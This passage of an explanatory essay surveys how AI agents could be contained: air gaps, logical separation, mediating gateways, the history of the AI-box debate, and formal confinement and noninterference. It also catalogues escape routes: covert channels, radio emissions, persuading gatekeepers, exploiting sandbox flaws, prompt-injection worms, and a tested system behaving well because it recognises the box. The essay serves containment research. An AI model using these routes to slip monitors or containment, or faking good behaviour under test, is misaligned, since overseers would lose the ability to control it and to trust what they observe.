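# Keeping AI-to-AI traffic apart from human networks: air gaps, gateways and the AI-box idea

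## What is separated from what, and how

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools over many steps to take actions such as running code or sending messages. Agents now interact with each other as well as with people, and several proposals would keep agent-to-agent traffic off the networks people use. Some rely on physical isolation, some on network rules, and some on a single gateway that every message must pass through. They descend from an older idea, the *AI box*, in which a powerful AI runs in isolation and its only contact is a narrow channel to people.

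The *AI side* is the network on which AI systems exchange messages. The *human side* consists of the networks, services and people outside it. *Containment* means keeping an AI system's effects inside a chosen boundary, whatever the system's goals are. The *permeability* of a boundary is how much events on one side can affect the other.

Unlike training an agent to behave well, containment changes the agent's surroundings. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with road safety, which relies on traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras as well as driver training. The paper groups the separation of agent traffic with measures that, like traffic lights, change the road rather than the driver.

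### Three kinds of traffic

An agent can message a person, message another agent (for instance, to hand over part of a task), or exchange data with ordinary software such as a database or payment service. A single job often involves all three. *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) gives the example of an AI travel agent that coordinates calendars, payment services, airline systems and its user's preferences.

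Builders already use different protocols for some kinds of traffic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how the Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and the Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to each other. Even so, ordinary software makes the different kinds of traffic hard to separate.

Traffic between an AI agent and software can also reach people. An agent that edits a shared calendar has in effect sent a message to everyone who reads it. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that handles a scheduling request and passes calendar details to an outside booking service, with no person reviewing the step. A network diagram would show this as AI-to-software traffic, but a stranger may well learn where someone will be on a given day.

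Two agents that can both read and write the same database can exchange information through it without connecting directly, so tool traffic can carry communication between agents. Traffic between agents can also give an agent indirect access to tools. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) points out that an attacker who controls one agent can have it delegate a task to a second agent, and so use tools that the isolation rules were supposed to keep from the first agent.

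Agents are also hard to recognise. Chan and colleagues doubt that anyone can cleanly separate agent traffic from software traffic in general, because agents can write programs that communicate for them. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to screen out bots, tend to be unreliable. A service could instead restrict access for visitors that click faster than people do, but this wouldn't distinguish agents from other software, such as an airline's price-comparison script. Chan and colleagues add that if agents come to handle a large share of digital interactions, very little software may remain without an agent behind it.

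A rule such as "agents may talk to agents but not to people" leaves most of the boundary undefined. Whoever draws the boundary still has to decide, service by service, which software belongs on the AI side, which belongs on the human side, and which both sides may use.

### Three kinds of boundary

An *air gap* is a physical separation between two networks, with no wired or wireless connection joining them. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) gives the standard definition, an interface between two systems that have no physical connection and between which data moves only by hand, under human control. People often forget the second condition. Shirey's example is a room with a computer on either side and a person who carries a disk across. The US Election Assistance Commission's *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2017) repeats the definition from a 2015 government glossary.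 An air gap in this sense still allows communication, but only through a person, who is a *gatekeeper* if they decide what may cross.

*Logical separation* leaves the equipment connected and divides it with software rules such as firewalls, accounts and permissions. The guest network on a home Wi-Fi router is an everyday example. A visitor's phone uses the same router and radio as the family's laptops, but rules in the router restrict what the phone can do. Chan and colleagues mention the same practice in hospitals and payment companies. Some hospitals keep different kinds of medical data on separate networks so that a break-in to one does not expose the rest, and payment companies isolate the systems that hold card data.

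Agents need more extensive rules than a household router's. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends network filters that limit which internet domains an agent's tools can reach, and filters inside applications that limit, for example, which accounts a messaging tool may contact. A *sandbox*, the restricted computing environment in which a program or agent runs, is usually logical separation on a small scale. Logical separation at any scale leaves the equipment connected, so a mistake in the rules or a flaw in the software that applies them can reopen the path.

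A *mediating gateway* is the one point through which all permitted traffic between two sides must pass, and where a machine or a person can check, limit, log or stop it. Many offices have one for email, a server that scans each message from outside before it reaches an inbox. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, has a gateway as the only controlled boundary between the agents and the external world, with its own series of checks on whatever goes out. *NANDA Adaptive Resolver* (2025) suggests gateways for agents that do not trust each other enough to accept incoming requests. Each agent connects out to the gateway, and none connects directly to another.

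These boundaries can be combined, and a gateway depends on one of the others. NIST, the US standards institute, has long called for both separation and a gateway. Its boundary-protection control, as worded in ND-ISAC's *NIST SP 800-53*, requires publicly accessible parts of a system to sit on subnetworks "physically" or "logically" separate from the internal ones, and outside connections to run only through managed interfaces. Without the separation, traffic could take other routes around the gateway. Drawing on Ethane, an earlier design for centrally controlled networks, Tran and colleagues likewise say that a network policy works only if all traffic passes through the point that enforces it.

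### Four harms

**Theft or escape of a model.** A trained model is a large file of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run it. An outsider might steal the file, or an agent might copy the model to a machine beyond its developer's control. In both cases the weights have to leave the isolated environment, so protection depends on controlling *egress*, the traffic out of it. An air gap is the most direct protection because it removes every automated way out. Logical separation closes the same routes as long as its rules hold. A gateway can limit how much data leaves and how fast, which matters for a very large file and much less for a password. *AgenticOS* also proposes padding outgoing messages to standard sizes and pacing their release to narrow any *covert channel*, a path that carries information although nobody built or permitted it for that purpose.

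**Unsanctioned coordination among agents.** Agents might share information or divide up work towards an end that no person approved. An air gap between the AI side and the human side does not prevent this, because the agents are all on the same side of it. It could even make the problem worse by giving them a fast common network that no person reads. The relevant separation is within the AI side, through rules about which agent may contact which, or a gateway between every pair of agents. The gateway also keeps a joint record. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, when one agent calls another, which calls a third, which calls a tool, tracing a harmful result to its source is intractable unless a central gateway has tagged the whole chain of requests.

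An agent might manipulate people by persuading, deceiving or pressuring them into doing what it cannot do itself. An air gap does not prevent this if people read what the AI produces, and the person who carries data across the gap is the most exposed. Separation can still reduce how many people an agent reaches and how often. A gateway can also restrict the form of what gets through. A number in a fixed field leaves less room for persuasion than a page of prose, but an AI that may answer only in fixed fields is less useful.

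**The spread of malicious text from agent to agent.** Language-model agents read text and act on it, so an attacker can plant instructions in a web page or document for an agent to follow. This is called prompt injection. If the planted text also makes the agent pass it on, it becomes a worm. Separating agent traffic from human traffic can limit the damage. Chan and colleagues propose "agent channels", dedicated routes by which agents reach a digital service, so a provider could shut the agent channel during an outbreak and leave the human one running. But such a worm travels in permitted messages, and a list of approved contacts does not stop an approved contact from passing on bad text. A defence therefore has to inspect the content, which requires a gateway or something like it. Chan and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could ensure that messages carry no such instructions.

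Tran and colleagues point out that rules about destinations can keep an agent away from unapproved services but cannot prevent ordinary leaks, in which the agent tells an approved service too much. For example, an agent may have permission to use both a health application and a restaurant's booking system, but it should not give the booking system medical details that belong in the health application. They propose adding checks on who is sending what kind of information to whom, and for what task.

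### A thousand agents and two hundred people

Much of the appeal of gateways comes from the number of direct links that would otherwise need monitoring. In an organisation with 1,000 agents and 200 people, if any agent can message any person, there are 1,000 × 200 = 200,000 agent-to-person pairs. If the agents can also message each other, there are 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500 agent-to-agent pairs. Monitoring every direct link would therefore mean monitoring 699,500 of them.

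If all traffic must pass through one gateway, 1,000 agents and 200 people need only 1,200 connections, one for each agent and person. Adding agents widens the difference between the number of pairs and the number of connections, because the number of agent pairs grows with the square of the number of agents, while gateway connections grow in proportion to it. With 2,000 agents and the same 200 people, there are 2,399,000 pairs that include at least one agent, but only 2,200 gateway connections.

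The US government has tried something like this with its own networks. In November 2007 Johnson (2007), in *Implementation of Trusted Internet Connections (TIC)*, told federal agencies to reduce their external connections to a target of fifty. By July 2008, according to Route Fifty's *Agencies make headway in reducing Internet gateways* (2008), the agencies had gone from 4,300 connections to 2,758, and the goal had become fewer than 100, with about 79 gateways planned. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* cites the initiative and explains that fewer external connections make traffic easier to monitor. The programme later loosened. *Trusted Internet Connection 3.0*, a federal policy page, praises the consolidation but concludes that the programme must adapt to modern architectures and give agencies more flexibility. This precedent supports counting connections, but it also suggests that a small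 fixed number of gateways is hard to maintain as the systems behind them change.

The figure of 1,200 leaves out a good deal, most of all shared services. If all 1,000 agents have read and write access to one database that the gateway does not cover, each of the 499,500 agent pairs again has a path, through 1,000 connections that the figure does not include.

Conversations between people are also missing. Two hundred people form 19,900 pairs, and any pair can talk in person or by phone. If an agent tells one person something, that person mentions it to a colleague, and the colleague types it into a request to a different agent, the information has passed from one agent to another, but the gateway has recorded at most two seemingly unrelated messages.

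The number of connections also doesn't measure the volume of traffic. If each agent sends 50 messages a day, 50,000 messages a day pass through the gateway, and if the 200 people had to review them all, each would get 250. Chan and colleagues caution that people may ignore warnings that come too often or are hard to follow. A gateway reduces the number of places to monitor, but people or software must still review the messages, and in practice software does most of this work.

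### What kinds of evidence exist

Whether any of this works is partly a matter of argument. An argument can show that a failure is possible under stated assumptions, but not how often it would happen. A mathematical proof can establish that no method works for every possible program, which leaves open how well a given method works on the programs people actually run. Design proposals show what could be built, but their security is a prediction until someone builds the design and attacks it.

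The rest of the evidence comes from observation. The record of air-gapped networks before AI agents shows only those crossings by human attackers that were discovered. Experiments on persuasion measure how often people open a boundary under the experimenter's conditions and stakes. Cases in which people carry messages for agents show what happens outside an experiment, where causes are harder to isolate. The incident reports of 2026 document how particular boundaries failed, but there is no count of the environments that held, so the reports cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. Security engineers have long acknowledged that even a favourable record has a limit. Shirey, quoting NIST, describes an assurance level as a degree of confidence, "not a true measure of how secure the system actually is", because that is extremely difficult and often virtually impossible to know.

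## How the idea of boxing an AI arose and was disputed

Most arguments about boxing an AI predate the agents that now exchange messages. They concern a single hypothetical machine, far more intelligent than any person, and a small group of people who want its help without giving it free access to the world. Nobody could build such a machine, so the writers reasoned from premises and imagined cases. Their conclusions depend largely on what they assumed the machine could do.

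### A faster mind in a locked house

The engineer Eric Drexler expected machines of superhuman intelligence, but thought people could confine them, physically or with built-in rules, and then examine and use their results safely. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) replied that confinement is "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house, with only limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly, so that one minute for the masters is almost two years for the prisoner.

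Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner, over some years of their own time, would come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set them free. In a magazine version of the essay, *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote only of a way to escape. The wording about advice is more informative because it places the means of escape in the output that the masters asked for.

Speed gives the prisoner more time to think, but no more information or attempts. If the masters read one message a day, the prisoner can send only one a day, however long it takes to draft, and learns about the masters only from their replies. Researchers disagree about how far long thought can make up for a lack of data. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) cites two opposed views. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, speculated that a superintelligent mind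 would learn much about how the world works from very little data. Dileep George, a founder of the AI company Vicarious, held that acquiring knowledge takes a lot of gradual observation.

Vinge also doubted that speed alone amounts to superior intelligence. He asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at high speed, would produce any human insight. He argued that a truly superhuman mind would be much more than a fast human one, which strengthens his pessimism about confinement. But it also means that the story of the locked house depends on the prisoner being clever enough to find a way out.

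He argued that built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, and that competition between people would then favour the more dangerous machine. This objection does not concern escape, and the same reasoning applies to physical confinement. A developer who keeps a system offline gives up some of its value, and a rival who connects theirs will gain an advantage.

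### Words as the way out

In a 2002 dialogue, Yudkowsky argued that however strong an AI's box is, the person guarding it is a weak point. One speaker proposes sealed hardware with a single communications channel to the original programmers. The other grants that this might work for an AI less intelligent than people, but argues that a "transhuman" AI, which thinks both faster and better than a person, would simply convince the programmers to let it out, and could probably do so through a text-only terminal.

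Yudkowsky argues that even a determined gatekeeper would refuse to release the AI only as long as they wanted to, and that the AI would change what they wanted. He tried this out in role-played conversations, whose results he called "strictly anecdotal evidence".

The dialogue assumes a clever AI, free-form text, and people who can open the box after reading it. Yudkowsky's rules for the role-play give a single gatekeeper the power to release the AI, and he mentions a committee only as a possible variant. A laboratory could require several people to agree, or accept numbers in fixed fields instead of prose. A transhuman AI might persuade the whole committee too, but the dialogue gives no separate argument for that.

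### A simulated world with nothing leaking out

The philosopher David Chalmers tried to design a box that allows no conversation with the AI. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of a talk he gave that year, lists his rules: create AI in simulated worlds, allow no "red pills", allow no external input, and go slow. In the film *The Matrix*, taking a red pill lets a person leave a simulation, and Chalmers wanted no action inside the simulated world to have that effect. People would watch from outside, but the simulated minds would not be able to see their reactions.

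Chalmers published a fuller argument in 2010 and concluded that a truly leakproof simulation is impossible, or at least pointless. To be useful or even interesting, the AI must have some effect on people, who must at a minimum be able to observe it. As soon as they do, information has passed from the simulation into their world. The observers can also release the AI by connecting it to the internet or giving it a robotic body, and many of the benefits they hope for depend on doing so.

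An AI that can talk to its observers could urge them to let it out by describing the diseases it would cure and the people who will die while they hesitate. An AI that cannot talk to them might still have formed a model of human psychology from reading human texts. It could then behave inside the simulation in whatever way would lead the observers to release it.

Chalmers therefore added the condition that information must not leak in, either. The builders should not communicate with the simulated minds or give them facts about people, and they should remove quirks that reveal a designer. He thought even this would fail against what he called AI++. His reply to commentators, *The Singularity*, describes AI++ as being as far beyond the smartest people as people are beyond a mouse. Such a system might find clues that its designers had missed, or plan for the mere possibility that designers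 exist.

The condition on inward leaks matters a good deal now because the language models behind today's agents learn from enormous quantities of human writing and so start with the knowledge that Chalmers wanted to withhold. His remedy isn't available for them, although his prediction that escape was certain concerned a much more capable system than the ones he expected to come first.

Chalmers was fairly hopeful about those earlier systems. He thought simulation would probably let people observe AI for an initial period without handing it control, and that it was almost certainly safer than starting with robots in the physical world. If the systems turned out well, people could allow limited communication first and wider access later. If not, they could leave the systems isolated or slow the simulation down. He was reluctant to switch the simulation off, because destroying conscious minds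 would be a form of genocide.

### Questions, protocols and two kinds of containment

In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined a simpler arrangement, an "Oracle AI" that acts on the world only by answering questions. LessWrong's wiki entry *Oracle AI* credits Bostrom with the name and lists physical boxing, manipulation of the people who ask, and the choice of safe questions among the paper's subjects. Another is "utility indifference", which means designing an AI's goals so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing some event, such as its own shutdown. An oracle can affect the world through people who act on its answers. The three thought it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous.

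In *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy focused on the channel through which a boxed AI communicates. According to Babcock and colleagues, he classified levels of communication by how much information they let through, and proposed a protocol to keep hidden messages out of permitted ones. He also developed the idea of safe questions. In the strictest version, the AI answers a small number of yes/no questions and the system shuffles the answers before anyone sees them, presumably so that the AI can't spell out a message in their order. Chalmers traces the problem to Butler Lampson's 1973 work on confinement in computer security, which concerned ordinary programs that might leak the data they handle.

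According to Chalmers, Yampolskiy held that people should never release a boxed AI, even if they have reason to think it benign. Chalmers doubted this, arguing that someone will probably build an unconfined AI of more than human intelligence sooner or later, and that it would be better if the first one were benign. On his view, the box has to hold only until people know enough to open it.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) divides boxing into physical containment, which stops a system from acting on the world except through set outputs, and informational containment, which limits what information those outputs carry. An air gap is a physical measure and the checks at a gateway are informational, so neither replaces the other.

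Bostrom also discussed tripwires, monitors that shut a system down when it shows signs of danger. They can help without making escape impossible, because if a failed attempt gets the system shut down, it can't keep trying for years as Vinge's prisoner could.

### What engineers asked of a container

By 2016 the discussion had turned to software that someone might build. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) considered how to test an artificial general intelligence (AGI) whose abilities and aims are still unknown. An AGI is a system with roughly human ability across most intellectual tasks. The paper defines containment as preventing the system from tampering with its surroundings without permission and keeping people's observations of it trustworthy during tests.

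Their main example is an AGI trained to get the highest score in a Super Mario game. It explores the game thoroughly and finds programming errors, which it can use like any other feature of the game. Human players have already used such errors to run their own code, which lets them set the score to the largest number the score field can hold, 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. If the testing software stores scores in a larger format, the AGI may be able to get an even higher score by breaking into the computer that runs the game. There it might discover the internet and other Mario games with low scores.

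This AGI leaves the game because leaving raises the score, not because it hates anyone or longs for freedom. The builders of a container therefore can't rely on the system being content to stay inside. The example also raises a problem with testing. People learn what a system can do mainly by testing it, and the tests may be dangerous before anyone knows enough to recognize the danger.

Babcock and colleagues drew up six requirements for a container.

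| Requirement | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| No unintended inputs or outputs | The system reaches the internet, signals by radio interference or stores information between tests |
| Trustworthy logs and debugging data | Developers see what the system chose to show instead of what it computed |
| Reliable automatic checks | The system removes or studies the tripwires that would stop it |
| Reproducible runs | Developers can't repeat suspicious behaviour in order to study it |
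| Secure reset | Changes to the hardware survive the end of a test |
| Isolation between tests | Experiments on the same hardware pass information to one another |

An air gap partly helps with the first of these and does little for the rest. Developers may add connections to get around a technical problem, and a system could signal to the outside by adjusting its computations so that the hardware gives off radio waves. Shielding against such emissions exists but is uncommon outside the military. In 2017 Babcock and colleagues accepted that a laboratory can disconnect its test machines from the internet, but objected that this does not protect the tests, the monitoring systems or the hardware.

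The requirement to isolate tests from each other is the most relevant to networks of agents. The 2017 paper predicts that an AGI will run on many computers in one data centre, connected to each other but not to the internet. An air gap around the building would not separate those computers, so a laboratory that wants independent test results also needs boundaries inside the data centre.

The software boundaries of the time were not strong enough to use alone. In the previous two years, people had discovered critical flaws in every major sandboxing and virtualisation product that the three authors examined (virtualisation runs a simulated computer inside a real one). The authors expected many more flaws, and saw no reason to think that any of these products could resist an intelligence greater than a human's. They therefore recommended five kinds of protective layer, including physical isolation,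 and detectors to raise the alarm when a layer fails.

How much extra layers of containment help depends on whether they fail independently. If a system has a one-in-ten chance of getting through each of three layers, and the chances are independent, it gets through all three one time in a thousand. If all three share the same flaw, the chance is still one in ten, so adding another copy of the same sandbox does very little.

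The two papers also separate abilities that Vinge and Yudkowsky had treated as one. Drawing on Bostrom's list of "cognitive superpowers", Babcock and colleagues match each ability to a way of escaping. Skill at planning and hacking helps a system exploit software flaws, skill at technology helps it find unexpected physical signals, and skill at manipulation helps it work on people. A system could have some of these abilities without the others. If it were superb at hacking but poor at persuasion, it could defeat a sandbox but fail to persuade a gatekeeper, and an air gap would help a great deal against it.

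### The case for an imperfect box

Earlier proposals had mostly aimed to contain a superintelligence, almost regardless of the drawbacks. Babcock and colleagues call a measure "heavy" if it severely reduces a system's performance or usefulness, "medium" if the burden is noticeable, and "light" if it is no more burdensome than using an ordinary software library. Limiting the AI to yes/no answers is heavy, stopping it from gathering information about its researchers between runs is medium, and firewalls and sandboxes are light.

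Their case for lighter measures rests on what developers will tolerate. A laboratory racing its rivals is unlikely to accept heavy containment, because it would fall behind, and one that doesn't believe it is close to AGI will accept only what is simple and convenient. Researchers may even disable a security feature that gets in their way. Light containment would probably not hold a superintelligence, but it could reduce the risk from weaker systems, or from a system that turns out more capable than its builders realised.

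Suppose, for illustration, that heavy containment prevents 99 of every 100 escapes but only one laboratory in ten uses it, while light containment prevents 30 of every 100 and every laboratory uses it. If all the laboratories run the same risk, heavy containment prevents just under 10% of escapes overall and light containment prevents 30%. But this comparison counts all escapes equally, and preventing 30% of them is little protection if a single escape could be catastrophic.

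The papers offer an argument about incentives and a list of things to build and test, but they don't measure how much risk any container removes. They still offer more than the earlier debate did, because an outsider can attack a particular container and report what happened.

In *Stovepiping and Malicious Software* (2018), Pittman, Espinoza and Crosby criticised researchers for "stovepiping" these parts, which means building them separately without joining them into one system. Pittman and colleagues warned that this leaves isolated zones of vulnerability through which an AGI might leak across the barrier. For example, a firewall may have no information about what a sandbox has detected, and a person who approves outgoing files may see neither system's records.

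This is a fair warning, though Babcock and colleagues had partly anticipated it by asking for overlapping layers and dividing the subject into seven subproblems to avoid blind spots. The two recommendations also conflict somewhat, because layers work best when they don't share flaws, and a single control system joining them could become a shared flaw. One compromise would be to share the alarms but keep the barriers separate.

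Pittman and colleagues also suggest that a narrow AI, one built for a single task, might guard a general one. They base this on generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fakes and another learns to detect them. The comparison only partly supports their proposal, because they describe training as complete when the detector gives each item a 0.5 probability of being genuine, which is no better than guessing. Their review also cites attacks in which voice assistants acted on sounds that people couldn't understand and image classifiers mislabelled altered pictures. An automated gatekeeper might avoid the fatigue of reading messages, but it can be vulnerable to inputs that wouldn't fool a person. The review reports no experiment on a gatekeeper of this kind.

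### Usefulness against isolation

Much of the dispute comes down to a dilemma that Chalmers stated most clearly, and which can be set out in four steps:

1. An AI is useful to people only if something it does affects them.
2. Whatever lets it affect them is a channel out of the box.
3. A sufficiently capable AI can use any such channel to cause effects that its keepers did not intend, including its own release.
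4. Therefore no box can be useful and also hold a sufficiently capable AI.

It is hard to deny that a boxed AI must affect the outside world to be useful, and that any such effect requires a channel. Chalmers suggests what is nearly an exception: superintelligent beings could leave millions of simulations running unwatched, with little danger to themselves, and gather statistics at the end. But reading those statistics still opens a channel, though a narrow one.

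So far, the argument shows that a useful box is never complete. The further conclusion that the box fails depends on the claim about capability, which is ambiguous. It may mean that for every channel, there is some possible AI that could misuse it. But a laboratory needs to know whether the AI it has can misuse the channel it has provided. Vinge, Yudkowsky and Chalmers give reasons to worry about some possible AI, and those reasons apply to a particular laboratory only if its system is close to the one they imagined.

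The amount of information a boxed AI can send out also matters. Suppose a laboratory asks it which of 1,024 chemical compounds is the most promising drug, and accepts only the compound's number. Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, the answer carries 10 bits of information. A 3,000-word report on the same question, at six characters a word and eight bits a character, takes up about 144,000 bits. That leaves room for flattery, a false argument or a hidden program, none of which would fit in 10 bits. But 100 such numbers add up to 1,000 bits, enough for a sentence or two of ordinary text, so any limit on output has to cover the whole series of answers.

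Limiting an AI's answer to a few bits limits how much it can express, but not how much depends on the answer. If engineers ask whether a reactor design is safe and build it because the AI says yes, one bit could cause a disaster. The AI would still be in its box, but containment, in the sense of keeping its effects within a chosen boundary, would have failed. The drug laboratory is better off because it can test the compound before giving it to patients. A narrow channel works best with answers that are easier to check than to find. Nobody can check a forty-year economic plan this way, and an AI restricted to yes/no answers couldn't explain one.

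So the dilemma rules out perfect isolation of a useful AI but leaves open how well a given box contains a given system. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, quotes Yudkowsky's distinction that "impossible" can mean either that someone has proved a result from stated axioms or that the speaker can't see any way to do the thing. Vinge's "intrinsically impractical" and Chalmers's judgement that confining a superintelligence is almost certainly impossible are both claims of the second kind.

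Yampolskiy tries to prove his claims where he can, and concludes that people cannot fully control advanced AI and can at best hope for "Safer AI". He considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and leaves average cases for later work. He accepts that people can fully control a simple program that plays noughts and crosses, but argues that there is no such thing as partial safety where the survival of humanity is at stake. He disagrees with the defenders of imperfect boxes mainly on this point. Lowering the chance of escape is a worthwhile improvement if a system could at worst damage some computers, but if its first escape could end human life, the remaining risk is still one that nobody should accept.

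### Boxing while alignment is unfinished

Defenders of boxing usually don't claim that it could work forever. Babcock and colleagues agree that it is "not a long-term solution for AI safety" and describe it as a tool for developing systems with more robust safety properties. These include value learning, in which an AI learns what people value and acts to further it, and corrigibility, in which an AI helps its developers find and fix its faults, or at least doesn't resist their efforts. A system with both properties wouldn't need a box, but developers are unlikely to get them right at the first attempt, and the box limits the damage in the meantime.

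This means the box has to hold only the systems under test, which may be much weaker, for as long as the tests last, rather than a superintelligence for centuries. Developers can also reset the hardware between runs so that a system doesn't build on its earlier attempts. Vinge's prisoner had years of uninterrupted thought and nobody looking for signs of escape, but a test system has neither advantage if the reset and the monitoring work.

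But a test in a box is useful only if it predicts behaviour outside. Babcock and colleagues point out that an AGI that knows it is being tested will probably want to pass, even if it lacks the property being tested. Good behaviour in the box might then mean that the system is safe, or that it has recognised the box. Longer observation doesn't settle the matter, because a system with a reason to pretend keeps that reason however long the test runs. Trustworthy records of what the system computed would help more, if people could interpret them.

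Boxing can also hinder alignment. A system can't learn what people value without information about people, and the same information would help it manipulate them. Babcock and colleagues suggested that some subset of this information might allow value learning without enabling manipulation, but they hadn't identified one. They expected value learning to weaken any defence that relies on keeping an AI ignorant of people, so other barriers would have to provide more of the protection.

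An undated LessWrong wiki entry on AI boxing takes much the same position, that boxing an AGI is unlikely to succeed in the long term but that trying may add some safety during development.

Chan and colleagues and Tran and colleagues, in their network proposals of 2025 and 2026, also treat separation as a supplement to other measures. By then, AI developers were already testing models in isolated environments, some of which failed in 2026. Unlike the machine that Vinge and Chalmers imagined, AI agents work largely by sending messages and using outside services, so whoever boxes them has to decide how much of that work to give up.

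## What can be proved about confinement

The mathematics of confinement predates the worry about superintelligence and began with a commercial problem. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. In a modern example, the customer enters his income into a tax calculator whose author might want to know it. Ordinary access controls keep the calculator away from his other files, but they don't protect the figures he typed in. He may notice if the program miscalculates, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

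### Lampson's rules

Lampson wanted to be able to confine any program at all, so that it could pass information to nobody except its caller. He didn't require every program to keep working under confinement, and accepted that one that tries to leak may simply get stuck. He sorted the possible leaks into three groups:

- *Storage channels* are places that the confined program can write to and an outsider can read, then or later.
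- *Legitimate channels* are outputs that the outsider is supposed to receive, such as the bill for the service.
- *Covert channels* are side effects, such as the load that a program puts on the computer.

A program that keeps no memory between calls and never calls any other program is confined. Lampson thought this rule of total isolation quite impractical, because even routine requests to the operating system count as calls. He replaced it with the rule of transitivity, which says that if a confined program calls another program that the customer doesn't trust, the customer must confine that program too.

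This rule is demanding for an AI agent. Suppose an agent that handles confidential files also edits a shared calendar. Colleagues can read the calendar, so it can't be trusted with secrets, and confining it would stop them from reading it. Either the agent does without the calendar, or whatever it writes there is outside the confinement. The condition about memory is awkward too, because many agents keep notes between tasks, and a later run with fewer restrictions could read them.

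Lampson calls a program trusted if the customer believes it will not leak his data or help another program leak it. To deserve that trust, the builders of an operating system would have to list every channel and block each one. Lampson thought the number of channels was surprisingly large but finite, and he doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in even a moderately complex system. He said his own list included every kind he could think of, and he described his argument as plausible. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes a covert channel as typically a side effect of trusted software working properly, so searching for faults may not help much.

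Lampson proposed that the caller should determine everything the program puts into the legitimate and covert channels, a rule he called masking. The caller works out the bill from published prices, and the service can turn the job down if it disagrees. The operating system then has to hold the program to the caller's specification, even if that slows the program down. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, a 1975 reply by Steven Lipner found that the storage and legitimate channels could be closed with little overhead, but that closing the covert ones seemed to carry an "unreasonable performance penalty". Lampson had already suggested the less demanding option of tolerating some leakage and limiting how much. For instance, restricting the form of the bill would reduce what it can carry to "a few bits or tens of bits".

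Masking works for a bill because the customer can calculate the correct amount himself. A caller who could determine an AI's answers in advance would have no reason to ask for them, so masking can't work for those answers.

### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines separation without listing channels. Its condition, *noninterference*, holds between a group of agents and a group of people if nothing the agents do affects what the people can see.

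To write this as a formula, let *w* be any sequence of commands that users give to a system. Let purge(*w*, *A*) be the same sequence with every command from the group of agents *A* deleted, and let view(*w*, *p*) be what person *p* sees after the system has carried out *w*. The agents do not interfere with the people if

**view(*w*, *p*) = view(purge(*w*, *A*), *p*)**

for every sequence *w* and every person *p*. (The notation is simplified, and "purge" is the name used by Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*.)

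Suppose an agent writes to its log, Maria opens a spreadsheet, and the agent writes to its log again. The agent doesn't interfere with Maria if deleting its commands from this and every other possible sequence would leave what she sees on her screen unchanged.

Suppose Maria asks the agent a question and reads its reply. If the agent's command is deleted, no reply appears on her screen, so the two views differ. The formula has to hold for every sequence, so this one case breaks it. A better design can't avoid the problem, because the formula rules out the effect on people that, as Chalmers observed, a useful AI must have.

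*Epistemic Temporal Logic for Information Flow Security* (2012) explains that noninterference rules out any program that conveys even one bit of secret information. Much ordinary software fails this test. As *Knowledge and Security* (2013) points out, a login screen that rejects a wrong password reveals a little about the right one. Programmers therefore use declassification policies, which *Type-based Declassification for Free* (2019) describes as controlled ways to release confidential data. Such a policy might let a password checker reveal whether a guess was right, but nothing else about the password.

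Noninterference also has a direction. A one-way line from the people to the agents would let the people affect the agents. Noninterference would still hold from the agents to the people, so the people would never see a result. For each side to learn from the other, noninterference has to fail in both directions.

Goguen and Meseguer intended their approach to cover partly or even entirely manual systems. If the model includes the person who carries disks across an air gap, the AI side interferes with the human side whenever that person brings something useful back. But a proof of noninterference doesn't rule out covert channels that the model omits. Goguen and Meseguer assumed that everything users learn from the system appears in its modelled outputs, and acknowledged that people could presumably get information in other ways.

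Rushby's report deals with systems in which information may cross a boundary only through a mediator. He called the standard definition "too draconian" for them. In one of his examples, secret information may reach a lower classification level only through a trusted "downgrader". A gateway has the same structure, since agents may affect the gateway and the gateway may affect people, but agents may not affect people directly. The revised test deletes an agent's action from the sequence unless the gateway acts on it afterwards. If people still see the same thing after the deletions, no information has gone around the gateway.

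This was hard to get right. By Rushby's account, Goguen and Meseguer's first treatment of such policies was incorrect, and a later theorem by two other researchers was also wrong, so he had a computer check his own proof. The proof doesn't cover how the mediator should behave, so a gateway that forwards every message unread would pass his test. Rushby remarks of another example, an encryption device, that specifying what the permitted components must do is a separate problem.

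Researchers now apply these ideas to language-model agents. *SPA* (2026), a design for securing agents that keep information between requests, distinguishes confidentiality (where sensitive data may go) from integrity (whether untrustworthy data may influence an action). Integrity is more relevant to planted instructions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a small programming language for agents, with a machine-checked guarantee for every agent written in it. The guarantee is a weakened form of noninterference. It is probabilistic because language models produce partly random output, and it does not cover what an observer might learn from whether a program finishes.

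### The harming problem

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) that no algorithm can perfectly decide which messages a gateway should let through. Their proof relies on the *halting problem*, the task of telling, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever.

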